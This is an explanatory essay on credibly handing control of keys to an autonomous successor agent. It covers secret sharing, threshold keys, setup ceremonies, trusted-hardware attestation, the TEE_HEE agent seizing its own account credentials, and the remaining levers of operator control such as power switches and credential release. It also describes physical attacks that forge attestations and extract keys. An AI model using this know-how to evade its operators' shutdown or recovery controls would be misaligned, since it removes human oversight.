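The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one doesn't. Suppose the secret is 7, and the arithmetic wraps around at 11, so that 12 counts as 1. A picks a random slope, say 3, giving the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and three holders each receive one of its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. These are 10, 2 (13 wrapped around) and 5 (16 wrapped around).

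Holders 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which wraps around to 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from 10 to get the secret, 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that point with exactly one slope, so a single share gives no information about the secret. To require five holders, A uses a curve with four random coefficients instead of a line. Real schemes work the same way but wrap around at a number with about 78 digits.

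The method protects a key against theft and loss, but it doesn't help B, because A knew the number 7 before dividing it and may still know it. A would have to prove that it had deleted the original.

### A key that nobody has held

The holders can avoid this problem by creating the key together. In distributed key generation, each holder picks its own random secret and slope, and privately sends every other holder a point on its line. Each holder then adds up the points it has, including its own:

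| | Secret | Line | Point for holder 1 | Point for holder 2 | Point for holder 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder 1 | 4 | 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Holder 2 | 9 | 9 + 5x | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Holder 3 | 5 | 5 + 8x | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum | 7 | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The shares are the same as before, but nobody has calculated the 7. The bottom row's secret and line appear only in the table, because no holder sees the other two lines.

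The holders can still work out the public key. In Schnorr's scheme, the public key for a private key x is gˣ, and multiplying powers of g adds their exponents. Each holder publishes g raised to its own secret, and the product, g⁴ · g⁹ · g⁵, is the public key g⁷, since the exponents wrap around too.

If holder 3 publishes last, it could cheat by picking any number z and publishing gᶻ divided by both of the other holders' values. The product of all three values would then be gᶻ, so holder 3 would know the whole private key. To prevent this, each holder must use Schnorr's test to prove that it knows the secret behind the value it publishes. Holder 3 would fail, because its secret would depend on two numbers that it doesn't know.

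A key made this way has no original to delete. A can transfer the money to the new key's address, after which B can ignore whatever A remembers about its old keys. The method is practical, if slow. The encryption company Zama reported that in November 2025, 13 organisations jointly created a key for decrypting data on its ledger. The process took about 55 hours, and each organisation sent 10.5 terabytes of data. The protocol would still have worked if four of them had gone offline or cheated.

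### Signing without assembling the key

If the holders had to put the key together to sign, whoever did so would learn it. Threshold signing avoids this. A Schnorr signature requires the number s = r + cx, where c is a hash that depends on the message. The holders create the random number r jointly, as they did the key. Suppose its line is 2 + 6x, so that holders 1 and 2 have the points 8 and 3, and suppose c is 4. Each holder multiplies its key share by 4 and adds its point for r:

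- Holder 1 gets 8 + 4 × 10 = 48, which wraps around to 4.
- Holder 2 gets 3 + 4 × 2 = 11, which wraps around to 0.

The line through these two points crosses the vertical axis at 8. This matches r + cx, since 2 + 4 × 7 = 30, which is 8 modulo 11. The two holders have produced a valid signature without either of them learning r or x. Bitcoin's original signature scheme takes more steps because the signer has to divide by a secret number.

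When the holders of a split key sign together, the result looks exactly like a signature by one person. Any ledger will accept it, but B can't tell from the ledger whether nine firms share the key or A alone holds it. An address that requires several separate signatures at least shows how many keys a payment needs, but not who holds them.

### One honest participant is enough

The successor's key has to remain usable, but some secrets are needed only once. Zcash, a digital currency that can hide who paid whom and how much, attaches a proof to each hidden payment to show that the payment follows the rules. The proofs depend on public parameters calculated from a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could counterfeit coins, possibly undetected. The developers called the number toxic waste and held a ceremony in which several people made the parameters together and destroyed their parts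 of the secret.

In most such ceremonies now, the secret is the product of numbers chosen by each participant. The first participant picks a number, say 3, and publishes g³, g⁹ and g²⁷. The second picks 5 and raises these values to the powers 5, 25 and 125, which gives g¹⁵, g²²⁵ and g³³⁷⁵. The exponents are now powers of 15, and to find the 15, someone would have to know both the 3 and the 5. Even with a hundred participants, the product stays hidden if one factor is missing. According to *SoK*, a survey of more than 40 ceremonies by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, each participant must prove that it knows its factor, that it has preserved the pattern of powers, and that its factor isn't zero, which would erase everyone else's contribution.

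The first Zcash ceremony, in October 2016, had six participants in different places. Zooko Wilcox, the project's leader, describes the precautions in Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*. Each participant bought a new computer, removed its wireless hardware, and never connected it to a network. Messages travelled on write-once discs so that investigators could later look for signs of an attack. The organisers published a chain of hashes of all the messages and recorded it on Bitcoin's ledger.

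A journalist watched one station in Colorado and described in IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story* how the team smashed the memory chips and burned them in a fire pit. Peter Todd, a prominent critic of the project who also took part, ran the calculations on a computer inside a cardboard box lined with tin foil while driving across Canada, then burned the computer with a propane torch.

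The journalist could confirm that the computer was new and that the chips burned, but couldn't audit the software. During the ceremony, the journalist's phone began to play the participants' video call, and nobody could explain why. Eran Tromer, one of the protocol's inventors, had helped show in 2014 that someone could extract a decryption key from a laptop's faint whine using a microphone ten metres away. Tromer thought it extremely unlikely that the phone had captured anything useful. An attacker would also have needed to succeed at all six stations.

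Wilcox conceded that all six could have colluded, copied their parts, and staged the event for the cameras. Wilcox knew and trusted the other five, but accepted that people who didn't know them might want more assurance.

One answer is to involve more people. A new protocol let participants come and go, so none had to guard a secret for the whole ceremony. According to Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC*, the first stage of the next Zcash ceremony accepted 87 contributions between November 2017 and April 2018, and the second accepted over 90. Many participants destroyed their hardware, and two got their random numbers from radioactive material aboard a small plane.

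Ethereum ran a much larger ceremony in 2023, when it needed a secret of the same kind for KZG commitments, which let someone commit to a large amount of data with a short string. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions in 208 days. Most people could take part in under a minute through a web browser. The organisers also invited 14 special contributions, which used random numbers from sources such as a satellite and a chemical explosion. Some of these participants worked on isolated machines and then wiped or destroyed them. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* (2023) explains that the secret could leak only if every participant colluded or every version of the software had a bug.

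Afterwards, anyone can download the 242-megabyte record of the KZG ceremony and check that each contribution builds correctly on the one before. Participants can also look for their own contributions. But Wang and colleagues point out that such a record can't prove that the participants didn't collude. Several of the ceremonies in their survey had only five to seven contributors, and many projects failed to keep the intermediate results or even the final ones. Checking can also be slow. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) cites an estimate of 55 minutes to check a single contribution to a large set of parameters.

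As with a deleted-key covenant, B gets much better evidence by taking part. If B contributes a random factor and destroys it, the secret is gone even if everyone else was working for A, so B has to trust only its own computer and the mathematics. Some designs accept new contributions at any time, so B can join late, but users must then switch to the new parameters.

Destroying the secret doesn't protect the parameters against every attack. In March 2018, Zcash engineers discovered that the 2016 ceremony had published some unnecessary values, because the research paper it followed contained a mistake. Anyone with these values and one valid proof could have forged more proofs without the secret. The engineers quietly withdrew the records and disclosed the flaw in February 2019, after the currency had switched to new parameters. Wang and colleagues report no evidence that anyone exploited it.

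*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) warns that a future quantum computer could recalculate Ethereum's secret from the public parameters, even if every contributor deleted their part of it. It would only need to do this once, because ordinary computers could then use the secret. Some proof systems avoid the problem by deriving their parameters from the hash of a public phrase, so there is no secret to destroy, but their proofs are larger or take longer to check.

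### How likely is collusion?

A ceremony can't give A' a working key, because the participants destroy the means of using it. A key split among nine firms with a threshold of five remains usable, but one honest holder is no longer enough to stop A from regaining control. A can do so if any five firms are corrupt, meaning that they would secretly act for A.

Suppose each holder is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. There are 126 ways to choose five holders out of nine, so the probability that exactly five are corrupt is

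126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.00083.

Adding the cases with six to nine corrupt holders brings the total to 0.00089, or about one in 1,100. This would satisfy B even in the mutual handover, where B could accept a probability of 0.13.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that one person, working for A, secretly runs all nine holders. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00089 ≈ 0.051,

which is more than fifty times as high. Adding more holders barely helps. With 21 holders and a threshold of 11, the risk from independent corruption falls to about one in 740,000, but the total is still 0.05. B should therefore spend most of its effort on finding out whether the holders are independent.

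A doesn't have to control all nine. If it secretly controls a few and each of the others is corrupt with probability 0.1, the chance that it can reach five rises quickly:

| Holders that A secretly controls | Probability that A can use the key |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1 |

B can't confirm that the holders are separate parties by questioning them online, because one person with nine computers can send the same messages as nine firms. The KZG ceremony required contributors to log in with a GitHub account or a previously used Ethereum address, but the Ethereum Foundation found that many contributions still came from single entities using linked addresses. This did no harm because the ceremony needed only one honest contributor, but it could defeat a scheme that needs an honest majority.

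Company registers, visits and separate hosting contracts are better evidence that the holders are independent. Conflicting interests are too, which is why it helped that a critic like Todd took part in the Zcash ceremony. Even independent holders may depend on the same supplier. All 13 of Zama's organisations used the same type of Amazon server. Zama points out that the servers isolate the key shares even from their administrators, and that Amazon would have to collude with the organisations to break the system.

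B could also choose some of the holders itself. Suppose A names three, B names three, the two agree on the last three, and any seven can sign. Even if all the neutral holders sided with A, it would have only six and would need one of B's. But B's three holders could also block every payment, because the other six are too few to sign. Giving B a veto over A in the original scheme would be worse, because B would need five of the nine shares and could then spend the money on its own.

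### Multichain

The company Multichain ran a bridge between ledgers. Customers deposited money on one ledger and received tokens of the same value on another, and the company kept the deposits under a jointly held key. Fantom, a client, said that the user agreement had promised a network of key holders "incapable of one-person control", according to the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024).

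Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from home on 21 May 2023. The company confirmed this only in July, in a statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). After the arrest, the team contacted the people who operated the key holders' servers and learned that their access had been revoked. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. The Block reported that the police had also taken Zhaojun's computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases, which can restore a lost key.

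On 7 July, someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. Fantom's lawyer told the court that the full amount was larger. Fantom argued that the theft was possible because Multichain's chief executive had ultimate control over the assets, as Multichain had admitted on Twitter. The court awarded Fantom about $2.19 million for its own losses. Multichain didn't defend itself, so the judgment mostly repeats Fantom's account, and the judge made no finding on who was responsible. Fantom's chief executive, Michael Kong, told DL News that someone connected with Multichain might have taken the money.

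If the company's statement is accurate, the cryptography may have worked as designed. The key could have been split across several servers, each with its own operator, and whoever controlled the cloud account could still have reached every piece. A customer who checked the signatures on the ledger before the arrest would have found them all valid, but would have learned more by asking who paid for the servers.

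A larger committee can fail too. In 2026 a thief took $12 million from Chainflip, a service for exchanging currencies across ledgers, using a transaction signed with Chainflip's own key. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that the service had divided the key among 150 holders, required 100 of them to sign, and replaced the key every three days. If each holder were independently corrupt with probability 0.1, the chance that at least 100 were corrupt would be less than one in 10⁶⁰, so a shared weakness is a much more likely explanation. Chainflip says it has found and fixed the cause, but it hasn't published the details.

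### Old shares and former holders

A thief who steals one share in March and another in June can combine them. To prevent this, the holders can refresh their shares from time to time. Each picks a random line with a height of 0 at x = 0, sends the others their points on it, and adds all the points it receives to its share. If these lines add up to 5x, the shares 10, 2 and 5 from the earlier example become 4, 1 and 9. These lie on the line 7 + 8x, so the secret is still 7. A thief who has holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one will draw the wrong line and get 8.

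The holders can also pass the key to a new committee. Each old holder divides its share among the new holders, just as A divided the number 7, and the new holders combine the pieces into fresh shares. The address stays the same, so nobody has to move money or announce a new key.

But the private key stays the same too. Holders 1 and 2 can still get 7 from their old shares, 10 and 2, however often the group has refreshed the shares since. Similarly, five former members of a nine-firm committee can rebuild the key years after they have left, unless enough of them have deleted their shares. B again faces the problem of proving deletion, now for several parties instead of one.

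The risk also grows with every change of committee. Suppose a new set of nine independent firms takes over each week, and each committee has the same 0.00089 chance of containing five corrupt members. After ten years and 520 committees, the probability that at least one of them could rebuild the key is

1 − (1 − 0.00089)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Former holders may also be easier to bribe, because they no longer earn anything from the job. If each is corrupt with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, even a single old committee has a 10% chance of containing five who would help A.

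A threshold scheme assumes an honest majority, and with a lasting key that assumption has to cover every past committee. Honest holders must also have deleted their old shares properly, including any automatic backups, because a firm that would never take a bribe can still leave a share on a disc that it sells.

A better solution is for each new committee to generate a new key and for the old committee to transfer the money to it. Like any key rotation, this makes the old shares useless for spending the money but doesn't protect data already encrypted under the old key, such as data meant for Zama's 13 organisations. It also didn't prevent the theft at Chainflip, where the thief obtained a key that was still in use.

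Deposits can make collusion expensive if each holder loses theirs when the money moves in a way that the strategy of A' doesn't allow. Five holders who steal $40 million get $8 million each, so each deposit has to be larger than $8 million. The nine firms together then have to lock up more than $72 million to protect $40 million. Unlike most safeguards, this one works even if one person secretly runs all nine firms, because that person would lose all nine deposits.

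The penalty is hard to apply fairly, though, because a threshold signature doesn't have to reveal who took part, so the rules may have to punish honest holders along with corrupt ones. Former holders have usually withdrawn their deposits and so can't lose them. A may also want control for reasons other than the money itself. It could compensate five holders for their deposits with a little over $40 million, and might do so if calling off a price war or taking B's computers were worth more.

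## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A can bribe committee members because they decide what to sign. If a computer held the whole key and ran only the published program of A', there would be nobody to bribe. On an ordinary computer, however, whoever runs the operating system can read the key from memory or alter the program. Trusted hardware is a processor feature that should prevent both. Most phones use it to protect face-recognition data, and Intel and AMD have added larger versions to their server processors.

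### How an attestation works

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe two main properties of trusted hardware. Isolation means that not even the operating system can inspect a protected program or tamper with it. Remote attestation means that someone elsewhere can check which program is running, using a statement signed by the hardware. Together they let A' create a key that A never sees:

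1. A starts the program of A' in the isolated part of a server.
2. The processor calculates the program's hash.
3. The program picks a random private key, keeps it in isolated memory, and gives the matching public key to the processor.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the hash and the public key.
5. A transfers its money to the address of that public key.

The signed statement is the attestation. Nous Research, an AI company that used the method in 2024, picks out its four most important parts:

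- the hash of the program and its starting settings
- a field that the program fills in itself, for example with its public key
- the state of the hardware, including whether it has the latest security fixes
- a chain of signatures that leads back to the hardware's maker

In simplified form, Intel signs a key that belongs to one processor, and the processor uses that key to sign the attestation. B can therefore check an attestation from a machine it has never seen, as long as it knows Intel's public key.

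The ledger showed B which address received the money, but B needs the attestation to establish who can know its key. If the published program has no instruction that releases the key, and nothing outside can read the isolated memory, nobody else can have a copy. B then has to check only one program and one machine, rather than every place A might have kept a copy. The argument from identical messages doesn't apply, because a cheating A can't produce the processor's signature for a program that isn't running. All of this depends on A being unable to forge that signature.

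### Checking one

B's checks go well beyond the signature:

1. Read the source code and look for any instruction that reveals the key, accepts orders from A or lets A log in.
2. Turn the source code into a program and calculate its hash.
3. Compare this hash with the one in the attestation.
4. Follow the chain of signatures back to the maker.
5. Confirm that the hardware has the latest security fixes.
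6. Confirm that the public key in the attestation belongs to the address that received the money.

The second step can fail because the tools that turn source code into a program often include the date or a folder name in the result, so two people who start from the same source get different files with different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone gets the same file, bit for bit. Without one, B can confirm that A' runs a particular file but not that the file came from the source code B has read. B would have to examine the file's machine instructions instead, which is much harder.

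A large successor consists of many files. Some systems cover them all with a single value, which starts at zero and changes each time the machine loads a new component:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the component).

Removing a component or changing the order changes the final value. B can recompute that value from a published list of components and check whether it matches.

B also has to decide who, if anyone, can update the program. If A can update it, A can add an instruction that hands over the key. But a program that nobody can update will keep any flaws it has. Allen and colleagues give the example of ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors that exposed programs' secrets and made it possible to forge attestations with software alone. The obvious compromise is for A' to accept only updates that both A and B have signed.

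A can use attestation while keeping some of its code private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes a system in which developers keep their agent private but prove that it runs behind a public guardrail, a program that checks what the agent does. A' could use the same arrangement to keep its plans secret from B. A public program would hold the key and sign only payments that the agreement allows, while a private program would decide which payments to request. However, a malicious developer can look for ways to trick the guardrail, and knowing its code makes this easier. The attestation also can't show that the public program is free of hidden backdoors.

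### An agent with its own passwords

In October 2024, members of Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, launched TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X every half hour. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for trusted hardware.) The people who ran other popular AI accounts had the passwords and could post whatever they liked. The team wanted outsiders to be able to verify that only the program could post as TEE_HEE.

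Giving the agent money was easy. The program generated an Ethereum key inside Intel's TDX, a form of trusted hardware that isolates a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The program never released the key. The X account was harder because the developers had set it up and knew the password. The program took it over as follows:

1. The developers entered the address and password of an email account.
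2. The program opened a browser, checked that the email account had no recovery options, and replaced the password with one that it had generated.
3. It logged in to the X account and replaced that password too.
4. It linked the X account to the email account it now controlled.
5. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions.
6. It obtained an access token, a credential that let it read and post without the browser.

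If only the password had been changed, a developer could still have reset it by phone or email, posted through a previously authorized app, or used a browser that was still logged in. The takeover is a form of key rotation, but the access routes that must be closed differ from service to service.

After the program reset the password, it produced an attestation that included the name of the X account. The published code allowed the program to produce this attestation only after the takeover, so the attestation was evidence that the takeover had happened.

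Phala, a company that rents out trusted hardware, maintains Dstack, the software that ran the agent's virtual machine. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* explains how to check the attestation and includes a timeline showing that the developers published all their code about three hours after announcing the agent. But the operating system's build wasn't yet fully reproducible, so people could download and inspect the finished system but couldn't fully confirm that it came from the published source.

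The agent's settings were another obstacle. The attestation covered the hash of a file that named the program and contained its settings. The developers couldn't publish this file because some of the settings were passwords for outside services. Instead, Phala provided a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof showed that the file had the right hash and contained the line naming the published program. This kept the passwords secret, but it also hid the other settings, and a setting can change a program's behaviour, for instance by determining where it sends its questions.

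### The control that remained

The developers openly described several ways in which people could still affect the agent. Its dependence on other companies added more:

| What remained | Who controlled it | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A release of the account's credentials after seven days | The developers | Take back the account |
| The power supply | The developers | Stop the agent |
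| The language model | OpenRouter, an outside provider | Change what the agent wrote |
| The accounts | X and the email service | Suspend the agent or lock it out |

After seven days, the program would print the account's credentials to a log that the developers could read. They could then recover the account or pass it to another AI. As anyone who read the code could see, the takeover aimed to give the program exclusive control for a week but was never irrevocable. The program was supposed to release only the account's credentials and keep the Ethereum key inside.

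The developers acknowledged that they could also turn off the one machine that ran the agent. For this reason, Allen and colleagues warn against confusing automation with autonomy. An agent with a digital wallet can pay for things without asking anyone, but its operators can still shut down its server.

How much a power switch matters depends on the agreement. In the price war, if B stayed in the market, A could end the war by unplugging A'. A would lose any money whose key existed only on that machine, so the switch is a worse override than a password, but it could still be worth using. In the shared project, unplugging A' would break the agreement without giving A the money.

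A' could protect itself from power cuts by keeping a backup of its key, but the backup can also let A regain control. Fairblock's *Unruggable AI* demonstrates a design where the program regularly encrypts its key and sends it to a contract on a ledger. If the program stops doing this, the contract allows an authorised address to recover the key. Phala presents the same design as protection for agents' wallets. But if A owned that address and could reach the power switch, it could unplug A', wait, and collect the key. Authorising a second machine that runs the same attested program in another building would be safer.

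The outside language model is now easier to replace with one that runs on trusted hardware. At the time, the developers explicitly relied on OpenRouter to run the model faithfully, even though the model wrote the posts. Allen and colleagues report that NVIDIA's trusted hardware for AI chips became generally available in June 2024, and that several companies now offer models running on such hardware. The protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all. Purely cryptographic methods don't require trust in the hardware but are far slower. One such method, which keeps both the model and the question secret, takes about five minutes to produce each word or part of a word.

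The dependence on X is hard to remove because X decides who may use it. A' could sign its messages with its own key and publish them elsewhere if X suspended the account, but it has no such alternative for a bank account or the warehouse lease.

### From TEE_HEE to later agents

Thirty-four minutes after the announcement, somebody created a digital token called $TEE, and speculators soon valued the total supply at $45 million. Phala said that the token had nothing to do with the agent or its developers, and that the attestation made this easy to verify. The attestation could help show that the agent's program had not created the token. But it covered only one machine, and the developers could have created or bought the token from any other computer, so ruling out their involvement would require evidence about the developers themselves.

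Other developers adopted the method. Eliza OS's *Eigen TEE Integration Complete!* (2025) announced that a widely used toolkit for building agents had become easier to install on trusted hardware. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which speculates about agents that keep running after their owners die, cites a study of Spore.fun, an experiment in evolving AI agents on ledgers that rely on trusted hardware.

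*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a commercial service that gives the agent less independence. Turnkey creates keys in trusted hardware and signs only requests that satisfy a policy. The agent can ask for signatures but never holds the key, which protects the owner's money from a faulty or hijacked agent. B would need to know who can change the policy, because if A can, A still controls the money.

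### Encumbered keys

*Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, calls a key encumbered when a person can use it only under certain conditions. In one of its examples, a voter creates a voting key inside trusted hardware, with a program that signs ballots for only one candidate. The voter can then sell that candidate's supporters a verifiable promise. The same program may let the voter use the key freely for everything else, such as payments. Like A, the voter gains by visibly giving up an option.

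The voter can still switch off the machine, so the buyer knows only that the voter will either support the candidate or not vote. Kelkar and colleagues note that a network of such machines would make the promise harder to break. A committee whose members each hold part of the key can also encumber it.

Encumbrance can show that someone was unable to do something. Some messaging apps let both people in a conversation forge its transcript, so that neither can use it as proof against the other. One of them can remove this protection without the other knowing, by creating their key inside trusted hardware with a program that prevents it from being used to forge messages. They can then show a judge that they couldn't have faked the transcript. B wants similar evidence from A that A never had free use of the successor's key.

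Signatures made with an encumbered key look like any others, so the ledger doesn't show the conditions on the key's use. An owner can therefore sell the use of an asset without moving it. Suppose a company gives an employee tokens that must stay at the same address for two years. If the employee created the key for that address in trusted hardware, they can sell someone the sole right to move the tokens when the two years are up, and the ledger won't show the sale. Cryptographers call this liquefaction, and people can also use it to trade votes, loyalty points and credentials that should belong to one person. It also has honest uses, such as letting a group manage shared funds in private.

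Liquefaction gives B another reason to read the successor's code. Even if A has never seen the key to the address holding the money, the program that guards the key may give A the right to withdraw half the money in 2030, and the ledger would not show that right.

### Proving free use of a key

An ordinary proof of knowledge, like Schnorr's test, doesn't detect encumbrance, because the hardware can answer the challenges for a voter who can't use the key freely. Kelkar and colleagues therefore introduced proofs of complete knowledge, which show that a person can use a secret for any purpose.

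To produce such a proof, the prover must pass the key to a local device over a connection they can monitor, so they can learn the key even if they had tried to hide it from themselves. In one version, the device is trusted hardware running a program that shows the key to its user on demand and produces an attestation of this. The other version uses a Bitcoin mining chip, which accepts only unencrypted data. The prover must solve a puzzle that takes so many hashes in a limited time that they need the chip, and solving it very probably reveals the key to anyone monitoring the connection. Kelkar and colleagues built both versions, with a program on Ethereum as the verifier.

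These proofs and attestations support nearly opposite conclusions:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An answer to Schnorr's test | Somebody in contact with the verifier can use the key, at least for the test | Whether anyone has free use of it |
| An attestation that a program created the key | Only the program's rules allow the key to be used | Whether the hardware is sound, and who can stop it |
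| A proof of complete knowledge | The prover has free use of the key | Who else has a copy |

A voter who has proved complete knowledge of a key can't sell an enforceable promise, because the buyer knows that the voter can break it. But the proof doesn't show that the voter alone has the key, since the voter may have shared it. A also can't use such a proof to show that it lacks a key. If A could prove complete knowledge of the successor's key, the handover would be a sham, and A would be unlikely to volunteer the proof.

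B could also use a proof of complete knowledge to check whether A is free to hand over an asset. Some assets can't move to a new address, and A may already have sold the use of one to somebody else. The proof would show that no hardware or committee restricts A's use of the key. But it would also show that A can copy the key, so B couldn't rely on A to surrender that asset for good.

Kelkar and colleagues also use complete knowledge to prove that one person knows two keys at once. The technique can't prove that two keys belong to different people, which B would like to know about committee members.

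*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) re-examines the approach. Both the mining-chip proof and a related idea, individual cryptography, make the prover compute a huge number of hashes. They assume that a committee or trusted hardware could do only a fraction of this work while keeping the key hidden. The prover must do the rest without that protection, and this unprotected work is enough to reveal the key. The work is also hard for an honest prover, so the earlier schemes suggest using old mining equipment.

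D'Antona and colleagues instead make each hash depend on the one before, so nobody can calculate them in parallel. Suppose an ordinary computer needs a microsecond per hash, and a committee needs a millisecond because its members have to exchange messages. A million hashes in a row would take the computer one second and the committee almost 17 minutes. Far fewer hashes are then enough to expose a committee, and honest people might be able to use ordinary computers. Trusted hardware doesn't have to exchange messages, so D'Antona and colleagues propose a second version that also needs a lot of memory throughout, which protects better against such hardware.

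### The attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers announced WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on trusted hardware that require physical access to the server.

WireTap and Battering RAM both affected SGX, Intel's older form of trusted hardware, on servers with DDR4 memory. With less than $1,000 of equipment, the WireTap researchers could forge attestations that passed Intel's standard check. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an employee of the ledger company Ritual, reports that the WireTap researchers demonstrated their attack against four ledger networks. They joined the test version of one of these, Secret Network, with a forged attestation and received the secret that protects its data.

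In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that the problem extends to newer machines with DDR5 memory. They forged attestations for SGX and TDX using keys from fully updated machines, again for less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the equipment cost of such attacks at around $170,000. Some of the forged attestations contained nonsensical program hashes and still received Intel's highest trust rating. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from a different computer while their own software ran unprotected. They extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

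One of the targets Chuang and colleagues attacked was Dstack, the software that had run the agent TEE_HEE. In 2024 Phala had written that even hackers with physical access to the hardware couldn't tamper with the agent. A year later, Chuang and colleagues showed that they could break TDX's guarantees for every application that relied on Dstack. This doesn't suggest that anyone tampered with TEE_HEE, but its attestation was weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

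Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), says that attacks of this kind are outside what its products should protect against. AMD took the same position and planned no update. A software update couldn't repair Intel's processors anyway, so the weakness will last as long as the machines do.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that trusted hardware should protect against physical access, because its purpose is to let customers use a cloud provider's computers without trusting the provider. Allen and colleagues explain that the server versions guard against hostile software, and that their makers gave up some resistance to physical attacks so that they could protect far more memory at high speed. Both descriptions are fair, but many buyers had assumed that the hardware also protected against physical attacks. Schneier's objection is the relevant one for A's handover.

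### When the suspect owns the machine

An ordinary company that rents a cloud server worries mostly about hackers and dishonest employees, few of whom can get near the hardware. A owns the warehouse, so it can spend months alone with a server, and $1,000 is trivial next to the forty million dollars at stake.

Before contacting B, A could extract the attestation key from one of its processors. It could then run A' on an ordinary computer, copy the successor's private key, and sign an attestation that contains the right program hash, a perfect hardware rating and the matching public key. All six of B's checks would succeed. Reading the source code and reproducing the build wouldn't help B, because A can write any hash into the attestation.

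If A is cheating, it can send the same messages an honest A would, so a valid attestation from A's own machine gives B almost no evidence that A is honest.

A could also produce a genuine attestation and steal the key later. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network this way, extracting a private key directly from a protected program without forging an attestation. So somebody has to guard the machine for as long as it holds the key. If A had even brief access to the machine, A' should rotate its key on another one.

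B can't solve the problem by taking possession of the machine, because B could then steal the key from A'. In a mutual handover, neither side should have physical access to the machine.

### Neutral hosts and statements of custody

The simplest remedy is to run A' in the building of a neutral company. Large cloud providers have armed guards, biometric locks and cameras, so A would need help from an insider. Suppose A has a 2% chance of getting it. If B initially thinks there is a 90% chance that A is cheating (odds of 9 to 1), a good attestation from this building reduces the odds to 0.18 to 1, or a probability of about 15%. This is still slightly above the 13% that B could accept in the mutual handover.

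B also has to know that the machine is in that building. The Ritual employee's review distinguishes three things that people often confuse: whether the hardware isolates a program, which program is running, and who has physical custody of the machine. Attestations from Intel and AMD cover only the first two.

According to the review, anyone can download the startup software that Google publishes for its protected virtual machines and run it on their own machine. The resulting TDX attestation looks just like one from a Google data centre because Google doesn't add a signature. Microsoft signs a statement that a machine is in its cloud. But the hardware attestation covers a layer of Microsoft's own software, and outsiders can't confirm that the running copy matches the source code Microsoft has published. Amazon's Nitro system is the easiest to check, with a single chain of signatures leading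 to Amazon. However, it doesn't encrypt memory, so it gives no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access.

Intel has designed a more general solution called Platform Ownership Endorsement. A data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, and B checks that the attestation comes from that processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity and invalidates old endorsements, which would help if A had once owned the server. Small hosting companies could sign such statements as easily as Google could, but Intel hadn't yet released the necessary tools when the review appeared.

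In Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor, so the host's signature isn't needed. The project also plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but only human witnessing was in use when the review appeared, and the public could not search the project's register. Allen and colleagues (August 2026) also cite recent research that links an attestation to evidence that the machine is registered and in a secure data centre.

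A custody statement shows only that somebody vouched for the machine. A technician could have touched it since, so B has to judge separately whether the host is honest and how well it guards the machine.

According to the review, every ledger network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or introduced restrictions afterwards. Secret Network, for example, lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join without individual approval, but other machines need to be on an approved list or win a vote.

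A reader of the review asked whether it meant that trusted hardware doesn't work and everyone should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon instead. The author replied that the hardware fails when an attacker has physical access, which a guarded data centre prevents. B can reasonably rely on such a data centre if A and the host are really independent. A host can also face legal pressure, which matters if A is a government or has one on its side. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand.

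### Several machines at once

The manufacturer is also a risk. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the design stops it from working with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for fake hardware. They couldn't necessarily read a successor that was already running, but they could supply a false one from the start.

B can reduce its dependence on any one company by using several hosts and makers, but the review explains that this helps with some problems and makes others worse. If three machines run the same program and one gives a different answer, B knows that something is wrong, so extra machines make it easier to detect tampering. But if each machine holds the whole key, every additional one is another place to steal it. With a 2% risk at each of three hosts, the chance that at least one leaks the key is

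1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059.

Splitting the key so that any two of the three machines must sign together reverses the effect. A then has to break into two of them, which has a probability of

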